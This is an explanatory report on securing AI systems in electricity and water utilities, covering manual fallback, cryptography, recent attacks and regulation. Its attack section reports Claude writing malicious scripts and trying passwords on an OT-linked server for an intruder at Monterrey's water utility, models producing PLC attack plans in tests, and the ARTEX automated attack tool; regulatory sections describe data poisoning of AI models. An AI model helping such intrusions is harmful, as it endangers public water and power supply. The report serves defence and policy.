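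A dosing pump with limited capacity restricts how much chlorine a water plant can add, whatever a sensor or AI system reports. Suppose a plant treats 100 litres of water a second and normally adds 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 150 milligrams a second. A pump that can deliver at most 400 milligrams a second would keep the dose at that flow to 4 milligrams per litre, the US limit for the yearly average in drinking water. If the flow fell by half, the same pump could deliver 8 milligrams per litre, so the plant would also need a hard-wired switch that stops the pump at low flow. A smaller pump also leaves less capacity to treat badly contaminated water.

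An even simpler option for the distributor is to have the PLC discharge the battery only when the feeder's own meter also shows a load above 10 megawatts. With a real load of 8.4 megawatts, the battery would stay full and the false forecast could only waste money. To drain the battery, an attacker would have to falsify the meter reading as well.

Culler and colleagues also describe an exercise called Day Without Automation. Participants list everything that depends on automation, imagine 24 hours without it, work out what would fail and then add safeguards. The exercise is a structured discussion, so it can reveal a missing manual switch but can't show whether a crew could use that switch in a storm.

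The guide's scoring sheet for grant proposals awards one to three points for each principle. Under planned resilience, a proposal gets three points only if the applicant has tested manual operation for full functionality. This is a sensible incentive, but the guide contains no measurements of how much the method reduces damage from real attacks.

### Zero trust in operational technology

A zero-trust system checks who is asking for access and under what circumstances, even when the request comes from inside the network. Its designers assume that an attacker is already inside. Offices have widely adopted this approach, but CISA considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office methods wholesale to operational technology (OT).

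| Office practice | Problem in OT | CISA's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Install security fixes quickly | Many fixes require a planned shutdown | Isolate and monitor the device until the next maintenance window; update remote-access systems more often |
| Scan the network for weaknesses | A scan can knock an old device offline | Listen to existing traffic |
| Give everyone an individual account with a second proof of identity | Many old controllers do not support this, and a lockout could be dangerous | Check identity at a gateway; keep audited emergency accounts |
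| Encrypt everything | Encryption can add delay, and an expired certificate can stop communication | Sign messages first; encrypt data that enters or leaves the control network |
| Run security software that reports to a supplier's cloud | Isolated networks prohibit the connection, and some devices cannot run the software | Send updates through a staging server; monitor from outside the device |

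A security measure that works well elsewhere can be too slow for a substation. Relays there may have only about three milliseconds to pass on a message to disconnect a fault. If an identity server took 50 milliseconds to approve each message, the protection would act too late. The distributor should therefore check engineers' identities when they connect to change a relay's settings.

CISA also advises utilities to decide who may disconnect which systems during an attack. The distributor could let any shift engineer cut the cloud connection, since it would lose only the forecast. Cutting SCADA off from the substations would leave operators unable to see the network, so someone more senior should make that decision. If an attacker reached a safety network, CISA suggests a shutdown may be better because it limits the harm to lost money.

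*New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a 2026 article from The IT Nerd, quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, as saying that utilities cannot easily replace many old systems and cannot isolate some of them without serious operational problems. Strand was commenting on an industry coalition's recommendations, but his objection also applies to CISA's. It is much less persuasive for AI projects, because most of their connections are new and a utility can decline to connect a model to an old controller even if it can't isolate that controller.

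### How long people can run a plant by hand

Losing the forecaster is a minor problem if engineers can use a spreadsheet instead. An attack that enters through an AI connection could also take down SCADA if the other safeguards fail, and that would be much harder to cope with.

In 2026, the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know.

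The sample covered many industries, so the figure isn't specific to utilities. Hinton (2026) also reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the answers are self-assessments and that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The 40% may be the most worrying number, since an organisation that had tried manual operation would presumably know how it went.

Executives were much more confident in a separate, smaller survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised their office IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The two surveys can't be compared directly, because losing office IT may leave the control systems intact. But Zorz also reports that only 58% of the executives' exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to attend.

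Real incidents can last far longer than 48 hours. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware cases in the survey took a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. Hoffman reports that almost 20% of incidents in SANS's 2025 survey took more than a month to remediate. A site may resume production before that work ends, however.

Staff numbers are a constraint. If the distributor has 40 substations, keeping two people at each in 12-hour shifts takes 160 trained staff. With 40 people, it could cover only the ten most important sites. Local automation reduces the need for staff because relays still disconnect faults and a PLC can keep filling a water tank without SCADA. But 68% of SANS's respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

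In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged the devices that linked substations to the control rooms, so some sites still needed manual operation months later. The companies had staff who were used to working this way, but a more automated utility may not.

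CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose manual skills. There is little direct evidence from utilities, but there are studies of other professions. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even with little practice, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments without automation. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. After the introduction, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

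If the same pattern holds in control rooms, operators will remember how to close a breaker but become worse at judging whether they should. Practice should therefore include diagnosis and planning. The distributor could have its engineers plan one day a month without the forecaster, then compare their plan with the model's.

Among organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% overall. These recovery times are estimates, and better-run organisations may simply be more likely both to test and to recover quickly. Still, testing costs little compared with a long outage. SANS advises running the tests with the operators who would work in manual mode (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*).

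### Replaceable cryptography

Message authentication, signed models and secure cloud accounts all depend on cryptography, which can fail decades before the equipment that uses it is due to be retired. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

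The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

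A utility can't move that quickly. Suppose the distributor's 300,000 smart meters accept new firmware only if it carries a valid signature, and the method for checking signatures is fixed in each meter's permanent memory. If someone learns to forge those signatures, the distributor can't rely on a remote update to fix the meters, because they would accept the attacker's firmware too. At 15 meters a day each, 50 crews would need 400 working days to replace them all.

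Replaceable cryptography lets the owner change the algorithm without changing the device. The device needs spare memory and a message format that allows for longer keys and signatures. It could also require two signatures based on unrelated mathematical problems for each firmware update, so that a forger would have to break both. Once the utility retires an algorithm, the device must refuse it, or an attacker could still request it.

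Post-quantum signatures may be too long for some slow links. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. On an old 9,600-bit-per-second connection, the elliptic-curve signature takes 0.05 seconds to send and the ML-DSA signature takes about two seconds, which is half of a four-second SCADA cycle. Such a link could carry post-quantum signatures for occasional firmware updates and use short codes based on shared keys for readings. Those codes are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, but because the December statement named no algorithms, utilities can't yet tell which of their methods it concerns.

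Post-quantum methods can fail too. In 2022, an attack by Castryck and Decru took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of the US selection process. A utility that replaces one permanent algorithm with another would therefore have the same problem if the new one failed.

The distributor can put a gateway in front of each group of devices that it can't update. CISA recommends this for old protocols, with the gateway encrypting and authenticating the devices' traffic. Replacing the cryptography in 40 substation gateways is a manageable project, but the wiring between each gateway and its devices stays unprotected.

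## Attacks on utilities in 2025 and 2026 and the attackers' use of AI

In the best-documented attacks on utilities in 2025 and 2026, where investigators could establish how the attackers got in, they usually found exposed devices, default passwords or accounts without two-factor authentication. Better cryptography would have done little to stop these attacks. Some attackers also used AI to write their software or explore a victim's network, which is different from interfering with a utility's own AI system.

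### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams.

Each farm had a firewall that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. Once inside, they used default passwords to reach remote terminal units and disabled them by installing corrupted firmware or deleting their files. They also disabled a few protective relays and wiped some operators' computers. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them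 remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

The attackers failed to break into operators' computers that didn't have the default administrator password, and those computers were left undamaged. Some remote terminal units could check the signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned this feature on. Turning it on might not have stopped the attackers, because it had a flaw that let them bypass the check.

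Intruders had been stealing information from the large heat and power plant for months. The earliest traces CERT Polska found date from March 2025, although it could not confirm that the same people were responsible throughout the year. On 29 December the attackers tried to destroy data across the plant's network, but the plant's security software blocked them.

A senior minister said the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout, The Record reported. CERT Polska, however, found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

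The most serious physical effect was at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

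The attackers had reached this plant through a wind farm. The farm's cellular router was connected to a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with energy sites. Any device on the network could contact any other, so the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. They explored the plant's systems for a week before the attack. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that entered an OT network this way, but it found the same weak setting at many Polish companies. If the example distributor collects meter readings over a private mobile network, it should trust that network no more than it trusts the internet.

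CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* (Ormiston, 2026) reported that Britain and the European Union also blamed the FSB in July 2026 and announced joint sanctions. Governments may have intelligence that the companies lacked, but outsiders can't check it.

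### Water utilities and a British power plant

Some attackers need very little skill. In December 2025, US agencies described pro-Russian activist groups that used poorly secured remote-desktop connections to reach OT control devices. The Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises the agencies' assessment that these attacks had less impact than those of more advanced groups.

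In April 2026, US agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were targeting water and energy systems (Bloomberg, 2026). A much larger wave of attacks followed in July. *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that more than 30 utilities in the state were affected. Within days, officials reported attacks in several states. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026).

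According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions aimed at PLCs by early August. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials there issued precautionary boil-water notices. Such notices are sensible because low pressure can let contaminated water seep into pipes.

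Alpena Township, Michigan, lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems in a cyberattack on 27 July but kept both services running. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* reported that it was still unclear how the attackers got in.

The evidence about who attacked the water utilities is weaker than in the Polish case. TechRadar reported "indications of Iranian involvement" in Minnesota, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects on 20 August.

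Sabin also cites a *Telegraph* report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The shutdown reportedly did not affect the wider power supply. An expert at the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the US and British incidents. As of late August, the type of plant and the equipment involved were still unknown, so this case is hard to assess.

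### An AI-assisted break-in in Monterrey

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos for help. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

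The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and improve the tools. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. Claude wrote a main script of 17,000 lines, and within two days it developed a simple program for controlling hacked computers into a much more capable one. Dragos estimates that work of this kind would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

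The attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to industrial systems, identified it as a valuable target and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network. The server's login page required only a single password, so the utility may have been somewhat lucky.

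Dragos concluded that the models had contributed no new methods for attacking OT. They mainly saved time, and they helped an attacker with little apparent knowledge of industrial systems to recognise one. This could be a serious problem for small utilities that have relied on obscurity for protection.

### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of an active threat to a widely used family of PLCs. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), covers equipment in energy, water, manufacturing, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

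The agencies had seen attackers use internet scanning services to find PLCs that were exposed or poorly separated from other networks. The attackers used scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools to get into devices with default or weak login settings. These scripts could read and change a PLC's memory, settings and control program. The agencies believe the attackers were probably testing their techniques and studying the sites to prepare for later disruption. Some of the targeted models are built for safety functions, so a plant that relies on them for protection could lose both its control and safety systems to the same technique.

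The agencies' term "AI-assisted development" means that attackers use AI to write these scripts from public information and improve them quickly. Attackers then need far less expertise and time, and can adapt more easily when a defence blocks one approach. The term does not imply that AI chose the targets or ran the attacks without people.

| Subject | What the agencies reported | What they did not claim |
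|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Active, persistent reconnaissance | Who was responsible |
| Victims | US installations, with six sectors most targeted | Names or a number of victims |
| AI | Attackers used it to write and refine scripts | Which model they used, or that they attacked any utility's AI system |
| Flaws | Known vulnerabilities and weak settings | A newly discovered flaw in the PLCs |
| Harm | Possible equipment damage, safety incidents and loss of service | That any of this had happened |

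The agencies also didn't explain how they knew AI had written the scripts. Siemens told reporters that it had identified no unknown vulnerabilities and no increase in attacks, according to TechCentral.ie. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advisory, because a manufacturer may not hear about an intrusion that the equipment's owner hasn't noticed.

Most of the defences the agencies recommend are familiar. They advise utilities to list their S7 controllers, disconnect them from the internet, install fixes, set passwords and turn on write protection. They also advise looking for changes with no matching work order and connections too regular to come from a person, and suggest one-way gateways for connections to the historian. They warn that some owners don't know their PLCs are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access.

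### Tests of AI models against industrial equipment

Forescout tested whether AI could help adapt an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, from one PLC model to another, and published the test around the start of September 2026. Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against PLCs used by water utilities. Paganini (2026) reported in *$536 and 8 Hours* that the work took eight hours and cost $536.

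Claude had a lot of help. Forescout's researchers had already exploited the same flaw on the first PLC, and a researcher worked with the model at each stage. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that Claude could use analysis tools, test code on the real device and ask the researcher for more information. In one session, Claude misread the PLC's software and produced an exploit that did not work.

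The test therefore shows that AI can help experts who already have a head start, but it doesn't show what a beginner could achieve. A later AI-generated program permanently destroyed the PLC by accident. An attacker who only wanted to explore a water plant could make the same mistake.

In October, the security company Frenos reported a broader test of ten models. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets and asked it to work out the steps needed to reach a particular goal. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, gives these results:

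| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three that the researchers considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or explain why some models it classed as frontier did so much worse than the best three. If it divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, and the strongest US open-weight model succeeded about 13 times.

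A successful plan may still fail as an attack, because real networks contain equipment that is missing from the attacker's notes, and a wrong command may alert the operators. On the other hand, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder said that better software could have improved their results. The 36.2% score is far below the best scores, but it is still a concern because a developer can't suspend an attacker's access to a model whose weights are already public.

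### British and FBI warnings

On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. CyberScoop covered the warning in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

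The FBI then warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI did not identify the attackers, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations.

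The FBI's notice is mainly about ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Criminals and other attackers began misusing it within weeks of its release in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), ARTEX automates much of an attack, from exploring a network to stealing data, while people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI didn't say how many incidents there were or name any victims, so readers can't tell from the notice whether any utility lost service.

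ARTEX was no longer available on GitHub after 8 October, but this seems to have had little effect. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which had first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically. The distributor could safely do this for its office computers and cloud accounts. Automatically disconnecting SCADA in response to a false alarm would be much riskier.

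### Whether any attack reached a utility's AI system

None of these accounts reports a confirmed attack on the data, model or endpoint of a utility's AI system. The table sorts the cases by what the attackers touched.

| Case | Equipment reached | Physical effect | Blamed on | AI system touched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Remote terminal units, relays, operators' computers | None, but loss of remote control | Group linked to Russia's FSB | None reported |
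| Large Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Office computers and servers | None | Same group | None reported |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | PLCs and network devices | Turbine stopped briefly | CERT Polska's follow-up names nobody | None reported |
| US water utilities, July and August 2026 | PLCs | Pressure changes, manual operation | Iran-linked groups suspected | None reported |
| Alpena Township, July 2026 | Remote monitoring | None | Nobody named | None reported |
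| British power plant, summer 2026 | Unknown | Four-day shutdown | Iran-backed hackers, according to the *Telegraph* | Unknown |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Office network | None | Unknown attacker | None reported; attacker used AI |
| Siemens PLC campaign, August 2026 | PLCs | None reported | Nobody named | None reported; attackers used AI |

The activists' attacks of 2025 also reached ordinary control devices. The FBI's warning gives no details of individual victims, so it can't be classified this way.

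The Monterrey attack may have come closest to an attack on AI data. Claude tried to enter a server that passes information between the control systems and the office network, and a forecasting pipeline would often collect its readings from such a server. An attacker who controlled the server could perhaps have altered those readings. The Polish attack may also have affected AI data indirectly. If a distribution company was using live readings from the farms to forecast wind and solar output, its model would have lost that data when the operators did.

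The break-ins at Hugging Face and Fireworks AI did reach AI models or datasets, but neither company is a utility.

### How much the record can show

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened, because a false forecast would be much easier to overlook than a stopped turbine. Even when the turbine at the smaller Polish plant shut down, staff first blamed contractors doing maintenance there and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents that day, and the investigation took more than three months.

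If attackers had altered models or data at ten utilities, and each utility had a 5% chance of discovering and publicly reporting it, the chance of seeing no public case would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred such attacks, it would fall to 0.6%. The 5% is only a guess, but the calculation suggests that the absence of public cases is better evidence against widespread attacks than against a handful.

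Investigators also lose evidence during recovery. The attackers in Poland reset devices to hide their activity, and the plant's operators erased the PLCs' logs when they restored the devices. Restarting a heat plant quickly was reasonable in December, but a utility that suspects its forecasting model has been compromised can usually wait. It should copy the model, its inputs and its logs before restoring an older version.

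Public reports are also more likely to cover attacks with visible effects. A utility has to make a boil-water notice public, but it may see no reason to tell anyone if it finds a few altered training records. CERT Polska asks companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which would help reduce this bias.

Much of the remaining information comes from companies that sell security products. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, told Greig that the activity against Siemens PLCs was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects. This fits the agencies' assessment, but Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes an executive at GuidePoint Security who said that preparing an attack on one unusual target took "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. Forescout's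 experts needed more than 150 times as much money and time to adapt an exploit they already understood. The tasks differ, but Forescout's figures are a better guide because they were measured.

But security companies don't always exaggerate the threat. Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, argued that claims about AI disrupting infrastructure on its own went beyond what investigators were seeing. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State, told Alspach that many OT attacks require nothing particularly novel, and that AI lets attackers carry out more of them, faster.

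## Rules, guidance and the means of smaller utilities

Many of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 relied on weaknesses that cost little to fix, such as default passwords and exposed devices. Whether a utility has a legal duty to fix them depends on what it supplies, how big it is and where it operates. Few binding rules mention AI, and most AI guidance is voluntary.

In North America, owners of the high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The European Union's AI Act sets security duties for some AI systems. The US Safe Drinking Water Act requires larger water systems to assess their cyber risks. Since 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration has issued security directives to owners of the gas pipelines it considers critical.

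CISA's AI guidance, the NSA's data-security sheet and the AI work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are voluntary. The Department of Energy's cloud security profile for the energy sector, published on 1 December 2026, is also voluntary, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*. A utility can still make such advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

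| Instrument | Who must follow it | Places of attack it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI guidance | Nobody | Mainly the pipeline and cloud service | Says little about theft of model weights; sets no minimum levels |
| NERC CIP | Registered companies on the high-voltage grid | Parts of the sensor network; grid information in the cloud | Most local distribution; nothing specific to training data or weights |
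| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk AI, including utilities that build their own | All four, in general terms | Most advisory tools |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | US community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Automated systems in general | No AI rules and no list of required controls |
| NIST's AI work | Nobody | Mainly the pipeline, stored model and cloud service | Physical checks on sensor readings |

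### The joint guidance and supplier contracts

CISA and its partner agencies organise their guidance around four principles. The first is to understand AI, which includes training staff and agreeing who is responsible for each stage of a system's life. The second is to consider whether AI suits the task, and whether an established method would do. In a fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so it can tell whether the project has failed.

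The third principle covers governance and assurance. Senior managers, engineers and security staff share responsibility, and they test the system away from live equipment first. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafe measures, such as an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. The utility should also add AI failures and attacks to its incident response plan.

The second principle contains most of the advice on contracts. The right-hand column of the table suggests how the example distributor could apply it.

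| Subject | What CISA advises | Possible term for the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Location of data | Specify where data is kept, how it travels and how the supplier encrypts it | Readings stay in two named data centres |
| Training | Set a policy on whether the supplier may train AI on operational data | No training without written permission |
| Bill of materials | Obtain a list of software components and details of where the AI models come from and run | A new list with every release |
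| Notice of faults | Have the supplier report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | A call to the control room within 24 hours |
| AI features | Give the operator control over when they are on or off | The product must still display readings with AI off |

CISA also suggests asking whether a product can work on site or without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. A foreign supplier may have to give its own government access to data, wherever the data centre is.

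CISA's list lacks a useful term covering model updates. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering the configuration baseline that utilities record under the standard CIP-010. The baseline lists items such as software versions and open network ports on a device, so it wouldn't show a new model on a supplier's computers. The distributor could ask for two weeks' notice of each update and the right to keep the old version while it runs its own tests.

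A certificate would be simpler than a long contract, but CISA warns that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for OT. It points to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, including baseline security requirements for AI models, and tells utilities to check whether the documents fit.

### Which grid systems NERC's standards cover

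NERC writes the standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Violations can cost more than $1 million a day. The standards divide computer systems into high, medium and low impact, with much stricter rules for the first two groups.

A device normally falls under the CIP standards only if its loss or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. The distributor's forecasting model doesn't meet this test, because engineers use it to plan the next day's work. A false forecast could contribute to an overload even though the standards don't cover the model. An AI system that controlled a large power plant in real time would be much more likely to qualify.

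Local distribution is mostly outside the standards too, with exceptions such as systems that automatically disconnect 300 megawatts or more of customers' load to protect the grid. The standards also don't cover utilities in Alaska and Hawaii, or water and gas companies.

Even on the high-voltage grid, most of the OT that runs generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium- and high-impact groups, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). Because an attacker could cause a serious problem by taking over many small sites at once, FERC approved stronger rules for low-impact systems in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), which took effect in May. But utilities don't have to comply until July 2029, according to Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026).

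The rules also leave a gap between sensors and control rooms, because CIP-012 protects data that travels between control centres but not readings sent from a substation. NERC notes that the usual protocols for those readings often lack encryption, integrity checks and protection against replayed messages. Many utilities send the readings over lines leased from telecommunications companies, which hackers have also broken into. A utility can therefore comply with CIP-012 and still be open to false data injection on these links.

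### Cloud services under NERC CIP

NERC's current standards assume that a utility can identify each device it protects and put a barrier around its network. Folkerth (2026) explains in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that neither assumption suits a cloud service, because the provider may move a program between thousands of computers and access depends mainly on users' identities. Folkerth is a member of the team drafting new cloud standards but speaks only for himself.

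| What a utility puts in the cloud | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information about high- and medium-impact systems | Allowed, if the utility controls and documents access |
| Low-impact control systems | Possible under the lighter low-impact rules |
| Medium- and high-impact control systems | Very hard to reconcile with the device-based rules |
| A forecaster that fails the 15-minute test | Outside the rules for control systems, though its data may still be sensitive grid information |

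The rules on information have been workable since January 2024, when a revised CIP-004 removed wording that had unintentionally blocked cloud use. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* reports that most utilities with medium- or high-impact systems have still held back from using the cloud because they lack solid guidance on the evidence a cloud supplier must provide. *Grid Transformation*, by Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance in most of Texas, advises utilities to review how they identify and protect this information when they adopt new technology.

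Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC staff flagged AI tools' access under CIP-004 in their 2026 audit report. A utility whose AI assistant can search protected network diagrams should therefore be ready to show who authorised that access and who can use the assistant.

NERC has been working for more than three years on standards that better fit the cloud. NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024) records that the grid operator ISO New England and the company EDF Renewables submitted the original request in July 2023. The drafting team first tried to revise the existing standards and add a new one for the cloud, but this required too many changes. In August 2025 it decided to write a parallel "100-series" instead.

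The new 100-series standards would set objectives, and each utility would write a security plan explaining how it meets them. A utility would have to use the 100-series for any system with cloud components and could choose it for others. Most of the about 85 companies that commented supported the idea, but many worried about keeping two sets of standards indefinitely. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) identifies possible consequences for audits and supplier contracts.

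None of this is binding yet. The team published draft wording for four of the standards, and the informal comment period closed on 21 August 2026. In *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), the compliance vendor HSI expected a formal ballot later in the year. NERC's board and FERC would then have to approve the standards, and utilities usually get years to comply after that.

### The January 2026 roadmap

NERC's roadmap examines whether the standards still provide adequate basic protection. Its staff and the six regional bodies listed 34 security risks, surveyed the industry and assessed 22 of them in full. They made three near-term recommendations for the standards:

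- require multi-factor authentication for interactive remote access to low-impact systems
- study encryption for grid data that crosses public or leased networks
- give the cloud project high priority

The third is done. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that work on the other two began in May and June 2026, but both must still go through the standards process before becoming binding. NERC also plans to review basic security at low-impact sites and at smaller solar, wind and battery plants. The American Public Power Association quotes a NERC vice president as saying that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards.

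The roadmap includes attacks on AI among its risks. In one hypothetical case, poisoned data makes an automatic voltage system move transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power. But NERC recommends no AI standard, and the industry ranked attacks on AI 18th of 21 risks, with cloud compromise eighth. The ranking is weak evidence about the real danger because there were only 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 of the responses showed fatigue with the length of the list.

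### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main security rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In utilities, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

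The distributor's forecaster would probably not count, because it helps plan repairs and the protective relays work without it. An AI system that monitors chlorine levels and can stop a dosing pump would probably count. A voltage controller is harder to classify, since its normal purpose may be to save energy even though a fault could damage equipment.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against:

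- poisoned training data
- tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality

Article 15 also requires systems that keep learning in service to be protected against feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence its later inputs. It covers the technical attacks much more directly than NERC CIP does, but it sets no minimum performance level, so it doesn't settle whether a detector that misses 10% of false readings is good enough.

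The duty falls mainly on the supplier. A utility that builds a high-risk system for its own use takes on the supplier's duties. If it buys the system, it must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, but the EU's usual definition of these companies excludes most in which public bodies hold 25% or more, so many municipal utilities might not benefit.

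The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for this group of systems. The later date is more likely to apply, but utilities should check the amended text before relying on it. Systems already in service on the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

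### Water rules and NIST's work

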